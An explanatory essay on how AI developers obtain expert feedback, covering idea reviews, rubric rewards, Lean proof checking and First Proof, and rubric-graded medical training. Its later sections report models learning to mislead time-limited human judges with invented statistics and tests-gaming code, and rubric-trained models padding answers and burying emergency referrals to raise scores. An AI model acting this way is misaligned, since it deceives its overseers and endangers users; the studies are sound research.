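In an earlier study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang asked researchers to score ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and some from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers didn't know which were which, and they preferred the AI's ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the team recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each participant chose a topic, such as bias or factual accuracy, and was randomly assigned an idea on it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the dataset but not the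 central method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

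Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that their early lead disappeared.

Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas, but reviewers rated the code equally good for both groups and thought the projects followed the original ideas equally closely.

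A better explanation is that the first reviewers had to assume the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Once there were results, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simpler one or needed too much computing power. They also noticed missing comparisons that nobody had mentioned at the proposal stage.

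The AI's ideas were also less realistic about cost. One proposed asking native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers in many languages, and early reviewers found it exciting. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. In all, six AI ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way, and none of the human ideas did. Excluding these six did not change the overall result.

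If a developer had used the first scores as a training reward, the model would have learned to produce more ideas that impressed reviewers at first but disappointed them once the work was done. It could have raised its score by proposing expensive studies, since it would not have to bear their cost. Adding reviewers would not have fixed this, because they would all have lacked the same information. On most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards, and for excitement about the AI ideas, the relationship was moderately negative.

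The study only covered ideas about prompting, which are cheap to test. Current models are far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the study used, and may be better at judging what is feasible. The result is better evidence about reviewers, who would have the same difficulty judging an idea from any source. The final scores are also opinions, although they are based on experiments.

Feedback of this quality takes a lot of expert time. Experts spent about 4,400 hours carrying out the 43 projects, nearly 28 times the roughly 160 hours spent reviewing them. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to predict which ideas will succeed, but the training data would need to include ideas that failed.

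### Rubrics taken from published papers

Meta tried to get feedback on research plans without hiring experts to write the feedback or carry out the plans. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) starts from the idea that a published paper already contains much of what a supervisor would tell a student: the goal, the constraints, and the features a good study needed.

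They used 6,872 papers accepted by leading machine-learning conferences. For each paper, a language model described the problem the researchers had faced, without giving away their solution, and listed 15 things that a good plan must include. A second model cut the list to a rubric of ten. One paper, for example, was about automatically rewriting the instructions for software tools so that language models could use them more easily. Its rubric required the plan to work without human help, handle a large number of tools, and include a way to decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions.

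Meta then trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, to write plans that would satisfy these rubrics. An unchanged copy of the same model graded the plans. Grading was easier than writing because only the grader could see the rubric. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of items satisfied, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

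Using experts would have cost much more. At an hour per rubric, writing all the rubrics would have taken them nearly 6,900 hours and cost about $890,000 at Mercor's price. Carrying out just one plan for each goal, at the Stanford study's average of 103 hours, would have taken about 708,000 hours and cost $92 million.

Goel and colleagues used experts only for a final test. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes per pair, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. A score of 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

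| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. Goel and colleagues think the grader was bad at noticing wasted effort. The experts predicted better results, but nobody carried out any of Meta's plans, and the same kind of first impression proved unreliable at Stanford, where the AI's ideas also looked good but were hard to carry out.

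When all three experts agreed, they favoured the trained model by 31 goals to two. This adds little to the 70% figure, because if each expert had independently chosen the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, regardless of the goal, the expected result would be about 34 to three. The experts clearly preferred the trained model overall, but showed little sign of agreeing on which goals it had handled better.

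That makes it difficult to judge the automated graders that Meta used elsewhere. Three stronger models, voting together, had a kappa of 0.30 with the experts' majority view. The low figure could mean that the models graded badly or that the experts' verdicts were noisy. Only these models graded the plans for medical research, and their grades showed an improvement. Training on medical papers also raised the scores for machine-learning plans by 15%, so the model had apparently learned something general, which could be better planning or a style that graders score highly.

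### What a successful paper leaves out

The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan, which is high for rubrics that no expert wrote. But as with PRBench's legal rubrics, approval of the items doesn't show what the rubrics left out.

A rubric taken from a paper describes one approach that worked, so it rewards a model for guessing what the original researchers did. For example, a plan that stopped revising the instructions after a fixed number of rounds, or when a test score stopped rising, might work equally well but would still lose the point for comparing successive versions.

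The shortage of published failures can also mislead a model about which methods work. Suppose 100 research groups try an ambitious method and ten succeed, while ten groups try a plain method and eight succeed. If they publish only their successes, the literature will contain ten papers on the ambitious method and eight on the plain one. A model trained on those papers could not learn from them that the plain method's success rate was eight times as high.

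Meta's choice of papers adds a second filter, because all the machine-learning papers had passed peer review. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that another committee would have rejected about half of them. Peer review probably still removed a lot of weak work, since reviewers are better at identifying weak papers than at choosing among the rest. Rejected papers and their reviews would supply some of the missing failures if more authors agreed to release them, but they wouldn't include projects that researchers abandoned before writing anything.

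### More papers and more ideas to check

AI is increasing the amount of work that needs expert judgement. Many researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before or instead of sending them to a journal. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable, but they don't review them in depth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's September submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in 2026. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers.

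On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large groups can take turns submitting. The limit also doesn't address growth that comes from more people each submitting one or two papers.

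Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record each month now depends on how much time the volunteer moderators have, instead of how much research is being done. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so a researcher who makes a mistake in one loses half of the month's allowance. Avasthi is right that arXiv is rationing its moderators' attention, but without a limit the same moderators would have less time for each paper, and readers would have to do more of the checking.

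Under an earlier policy, in place since 2025, arXiv's computer science section requires review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. This moves some of the work to outside reviewers, who are also mostly volunteers. The Decoder explains that arXiv lacks the resources for thorough quality checks and relies on these reviewers as a filter.

Reviewing can stay as consistent when submissions increase if the number of reviewers keeps up. Between the two NeurIPS experiments, submissions grew from 1,678 to 9,122 and reviewers from 1,474 to more than 8,000, and the committees disagreed about as often as before. Finding enough qualified reviewers to keep up gets harder if AI lets each researcher write more papers.

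The same pressure exists before anyone writes a paper. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 respondents had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes of expert feedback, most of which AI developers never see.

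The survey drew its respondents from online panels, which may attract heavy AI users, and most of the researchers behind it work for Google, which sells AI tools. A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily a problem. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not assessed the quality of the untested ideas, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

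Scientists with a backlog depend on first impressions to choose what to test. Codreanu hopes AI can help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. The Stanford results suggest that developers should train and test such systems on ideas that people have carried out. This will be easiest in fields where the whole experiment runs on a computer, and easiest of all for mathematical proofs that a program can check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders, and calls for new ways to keep peer review going.

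### Reviews written by language models

Overworked reviewers can ask a language model to write the review. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. These figures are old, and models have since become much better at writing reviews.

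Even a small share affects many papers. If a model writes one review in six, about 42% of papers with three reviews will have at least one from a model:

1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 42%

A 2025 study by Shin and colleagues, cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), found that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. Novelty is one of the more subjective things that reviewers judge, so model-written reviews may agree with each other more than human reviews do. If NeurIPS repeated its experiment today and the committees agreed more often, the organisers would need to know how many reviewers had used the same model before they could call the higher agreement an improvement.

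The reviews from 2014 and 2021 have an advantage for a developer who wants human judgement, because they predate ChatGPT. Newer reviews cover current research, but a model trained on them would partly be learning from other models' output. Conferences could reduce this problem by asking reviewers to declare how they used AI and publishing the answer with each review. Some reviewers would not answer honestly, particularly at conferences that forbid AI use.

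## Checking mathematical proofs by machine

Reviewers of mathematics papers miss errors too, but mathematicians can check a proof without relying on a reviewer's judgement. They can write it in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant check every step. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

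### A proof in three steps

This is a Lean proof that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```
theorem even_plus_even (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement: if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m). The last line is the proof. Its three steps replace a with 2k, replace b with 2m, and multiply out the bracket using a rule from Lean's library. Both sides of the equation are then 2k + 2m, which completes the proof. If someone had mistakenly written k × m in the bracket, Lean would report an error at the third step because the bracket would no longer contain a sum.

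Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a proof counts only once the kernel has accepted it. It therefore doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof. Longer proofs build on Mathlib, a large shared library of theorems already proved in Lean.

### Millions of verdicts a day

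This makes the kernel a good source of training feedback. A developer gives a model a statement, the model writes many attempts at a proof, and the kernel passes or fails each one. Nobody has to know the proof in advance, so the feedback doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors, as the one for Humanity's Last Exam did.

Checking is also fast. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one checker can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. If checking an average proof attempt took ten seconds, 1,000 processors could check 8.6 million attempts a day. All of Mercor's contractors together could make about 1.3 million quick comparisons in that time. Repeated runs of the same checker also give the same verdict, whereas two physicians or two conference committees often disagree.

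Like any software, though, the kernel can have bugs, and a model could in principle raise its reward by exploiting one to pass a false proof. AI tools found several bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, although Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit one without being told to. Lean now comes with extra checkers written in different programming languages, so a false proof would have to get past several unrelated programs. Claude wrote one of these checkers, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that its method can't accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is sound.

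Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to check because mathematicians leave out steps they expect readers to fill in and rely on unstated conventions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a problem for which specialists assume that certain groups are linear, though not all such groups are. An automated checker can easily mistake that assumption for an error and miss the real error.

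Even the author of a prose proof can be unsure of it. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, wrote a proof in 2019 so complicated that he thought he might have missed something, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). He asked whether Lean could check it. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

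Without a formal checker, developers have to use model graders. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad problems in which a model checks each prose proof 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks are usable and all the usable ones pass it. The same model also writes the proofs, so all the checks may miss the same mistake.

### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians published 10 questions from their own research. They had solved each one but posted the answers online only in encrypted form, and anyone could attempt the questions for a week. *First Proof* (2026) explains that they wanted to know whether AI could solve research problems without an expert's help.

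The organisers had already tested the best public models. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. A proof almost identical to one of those two already existed.

OpenAI posted ten proof attempts from an unreleased model on 14 February, and its chief scientist said six were probably correct. The same day, mathematicians pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five because OpenAI now believed its proof for problem 2 was wrong.

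*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the experts who assessed Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, judged that it solved six of the ten problems. The experts disagreed about one of the six, problem 8. Together, the two companies' lists cover eight of the ten problems, including problem 2, which Aletheia solved.

First Proof's organisers had arranged no formal grading, so mathematicians discussed the answers on a message board. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* describes some of the answers as "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says the models also produced thousands of pages of garbage and can bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.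 Experts still hadn't settled the dispute over problem 8 when the organisers announced a second round in March.

It was also unclear how much of the work the models had done alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems.

### Twelve hours per proof

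For the second round, in June, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists as referees. The referees met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three referees graded each solution. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor repairs. One solution took a new approach that impressed the referees, but no system made much progress on a geometry problem.

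If the referees worked eight hours a day, the grading took:

30 referees × 16 hours = 480 hours

480 hours / 39 solutions ≈ 12 hours per solution

At Mercor's price, checking each solution would cost about $1,600. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems, produced all ten of its solutions for $117, or about $12 each, so checking one would cost over 130 times as much as producing it. The gap is smaller for the most expensive system, which cost about $480 per problem.

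The referees found that solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim with "standard arguments" or cited a paper that did not contain the result. A referee has to decide whether the missing step is easy to supply. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to treat a gap as minor only if they would trust a specialist to fix it and would not need to check the correction themselves. Lean's kernel will not accept a proof until the author fills the gap.

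The referees also disagreed with one another. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used their reports to build a test for automated graders. After excluding one weak system, which left 29 or 30 solutions, it kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. Some of the disagreements may only have been about how serious a gap was.

A third round followed in October with five systems. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution could now receive a negative score, while a blank submission scored zero for correctness. This scoring favors systems that submit nothing when their confidence is low, which would save referees a lot of time.

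### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper.

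Alpöge's code for proving the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read it once, which would cost $6.1 million at Mercor's price. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers instead confirmed the proof with software within a day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had checked, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this statement. Dozens of people ran the code, got the same detailed proof, and put it through Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious instructions in the original code couldn't interfere.

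Two weeks later, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model proved in Lean that a counterexample exists. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) reports that a third-party record shows the proof compiled and passed a check of the axioms it relies on.

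The papers also contain results that the Lean proof doesn't cover, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The lead paper reaches the main result by a different method. Morrison, who helped develop that method, points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that nobody has checked this version in Lean, and jokes that it may therefore be nonsense. Morrison has started a public project to formalise it. Until that succeeds, specialists will have to check the paper by reading it.

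Partial checking of this kind is common. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

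### Does the statement say what was meant?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

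People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, since a model may prove the easier statement and be rewarded for the wrong theorem.

Experts can usually spot such mistakes if the statement is short and uses definitions from Mathlib, as the Riemann hypothesis does. Other statements depend on a lot of new code. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Checking these definitions takes far less reading than checking the whole proof, but only a specialist can do it.

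Machines can find some of these errors. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) examined 225 formal versions of problems for which Lean had accepted two different answers, although each original problem should have only one. Two language models compared the versions with the originals, and both judged 187 unfaithful. Both initially approved 17 others but rejected all 17 after the researchers pointed out the second answer. The models may have reversed their judgments only because the question was leading, but a second answer is good evidence of a faulty statement. This method can't find a faulty statement that still has only one answer.

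### Whether a result matters and what it teaches

A proof assistant also can't determine which theorems are worth proving. The 2026 results on two standard problems in computer science show why this takes expertise. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had long assumed that no method could solve 3SUM in substantially fewer than n² steps, or APSP in substantially fewer than n³. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both assumptions are false, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened it by hand in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

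The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 reduces the number of steps by about 1%, before counting any extra work the new method needs. But the result matters a great deal to theorists, who had used the old assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. One earlier paper showed that a standard way of comparing tree-shaped data can't run in substantially less than cubic time unless APSP can. Since APSP can, that argument no longer rules out a faster method. The kernel would give the same output for this proof as for a proof of something trivial, so its output can't be used to judge how important a result is.

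A verdict also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code. Anthropic says people wrote none of the Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a project to do the same, ran the code himself but said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem since the 1990s.

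The Riemann proof is new, so mathematicians have more to learn from it, but they first need a version they can read. Five days after its release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a full explanation. Models may well write good explanations, but the kernel also can't judge whether an explanation helps a mathematician understand the proof. Nor can it judge new questions and definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider these at least as important as proofs, but have no concrete proposal for testing how good AI is at producing them.

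### Medicine, law and the laboratory

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. Mathematicians can choose their premises, but doctors, lawyers and laboratory scientists usually have to find out whether theirs are true. A program could still check some of their work:

| Field | What a program could check | What it couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | That a dose is within the limit for a child's recorded weight | Whether the weight is right and the child needs the drug |
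| Law | That a claim meets the deadline, given the date on which time began to run | When a homeowner should have noticed that her roof was leaking |
| Laboratory science | That a statistical result follows from the recorded data | Whether the sample was contaminated |

These checks could be useful for training because, once experts had written the dose limits in a formal language, a program could check millions of prescriptions against them. Experts would still have to confirm that the formal rule matched the guideline, as they do for a mathematical statement, and update the rule whenever the guideline changed.

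But many professional rules are deliberately vague. A court may enforce a noncompete clause only if it is "reasonable", and a lawyer could express that standard in Lean only by deciding in advance what counts as reasonable. If she set the limit at 12 months, the program would classify every clause as reasonable or not, but a judge could still strike down a six-month clause or uphold a two-year one.

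Experts also disagree most about the parts a machine can't check. Physicians grading HealthBench answers disagreed most often about whether a chatbot should have asked for more information. In laboratory science, a program could confirm every calculation in a paper about a new battery material, but someone would still have to make the material to find out whether it works.

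## Training models against substitutes for experts

Even in a small training run, a model can write 150,000 answers to medical questions. If physicians spent three minutes judging each one, the work would take 7,500 hours and cost about $1 million at Mercor's price. No program can check these answers the way Lean's kernel checks proofs, so developers use a cheaper judge, either a person with less knowledge or time than an expert or a language model with a checklist. Either may be right about most answers and still be a bad judge to train on, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves, including mistakes it misses.

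### Judges without enough time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training teaches models to fool people. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage, then argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

For the reading task, the team tried two rewards. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other imitated the judgments of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies. The team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

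Human judges then assessed the models' work on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the models had produced it before or after the training. The 35 judges of the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
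|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, so the judges relied on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

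The judges were limited more by time than by ability. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes around 15 minutes to read. The answer key for the reading task came from people who had no time limit.

Part of the effect probably came from faults in the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code gave the model only a short excerpt from the start of each passage, and gave the reward models none of it. GPT-4o judged the excerpts too short to settle 86–88% of the questions. Since the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to recognise it, training could do little except make the arguments sound better. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

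Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model, gave it full passages and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They tested only one setting and didn't repeat the study with human judges. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real judges can't read everything either.

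People approved more wrong answers from Wen's trained models, and the faults in the code don't change that. But the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training on human feedback, where the model and the judge usually have the material. It's more relevant to judges who lack the necessary knowledge. Someone with no medical training can tell which of two treatment plans is better written but not which dose is right, which puts her in much the same position as the reward model that wasn't given the passage.

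Other models can help such judges. One model can point out possible errors in an answer, or two models can debate, each arguing for a different answer while a person decides between them. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answering questions about a passage they couldn't read were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. The debaters could quote the passage, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Verifying quotations would help less in medicine, because a genuine quotation from a guideline doesn't show that the guideline fits the patient. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

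### How a rubric becomes a reward

The other common substitute is a model grader with a rubric. Such graders agree with lawyers about as well as a second lawyer does, and OpenAI's came within five points of other professionals, but those figures don't show how reliable a grader remains once a model has trained on its verdicts. The training works like this:

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria for a question and gives each one a weight.
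2. The model in training writes several answers to the question, often eight.
3. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met in each answer.
4. A formula turns the marks into a reward, the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.
5. The training procedure makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward uses the same formula as PRBench's scores. The last step then compares each reward with the others in the group:

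advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage means that training reinforces the answer. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero.

Suppose a mother writes that her two-month-old has a fever, which can be an emergency at that age. A doctor writes three criteria, and the model produces two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
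|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to have a doctor see the baby at once | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Gives advice on feeding and fluids | 3 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | 5/11 ≈ 0.45 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 |

Answer B scored above the average reward of 0.50, so training makes it more likely, although only answer A gets the baby to a doctor. B's lead is small, but with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives a lead of 0.09 the same effect as a lead of 0.9.

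The doctor could raise the first weight to ten, which would give answer A 0.63 and answer B 0.38. But training rubrics often have around 30 criteria, so an answer can make up for missing the important one with many more small points.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how this happened in a real training run. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on medical questions using automatically generated rubrics, then measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage was the score on detailed criteria specific to each question, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness was the score on more general criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

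For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in a long text.

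The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see what the reward encouraged. Naming one more item from the rubric, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase that kept the meaning. A model could therefore gain reward by dropping the most important advice and naming another rubric item.

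Two obvious remedies failed. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria, along with smaller changes to the other criteria, left appropriateness at 25.3. Limiting length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

ProRubric, the repair that did help, changes how the criteria add up. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer contains a particular serious mistake. In the fever example, the first criterion could form one group and the two about home care another, with a clause that cancels the second group's points if the answer delays urgent care. Answer A would still score 0.45, and answer B would score zero.

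ProRubric raised coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8, recovering about 38% of the lost appropriateness. An answer can still make up for failing one group by satisfying another, and the trained model's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

The researchers also compared four fields, using 200 prompts in each. The scores are based on four general criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

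| Field | Score before training | Change with the usual reward | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The harm is clearest in medicine, where two models that compared answers without a rubric both preferred the untrained model's. In science, one preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs because they were more complete, while the other usually preferred the untrained model's. Much of the fall in science came from extra material, which some readers may want. The researchers can't explain why writing improved, but suggest the model may have worked the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

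DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored these answers, and no clinician judged any of them. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, although using another model to write them made little difference. On HealthBench's set of physicians' verdicts, DeepSeek agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure of accuracy), but it did clearly worse on criteria about complex responses.

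The measured harm depended on the grader. Appropriateness fell by about 8 points in scores from a model in the same family as the training grader, and by 28 points in scores from DeepSeek. A developer who monitored training with a model from the training grader's family could easily have thought the loss was acceptable.

### Credit for missing content

The grader can also get individual criteria wrong. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the grader marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "Vacuous Credit". The same error would occur in the fever example if answer B said that some fevers in babies are serious and the grader gave it the five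 points for sending the baby to a doctor.

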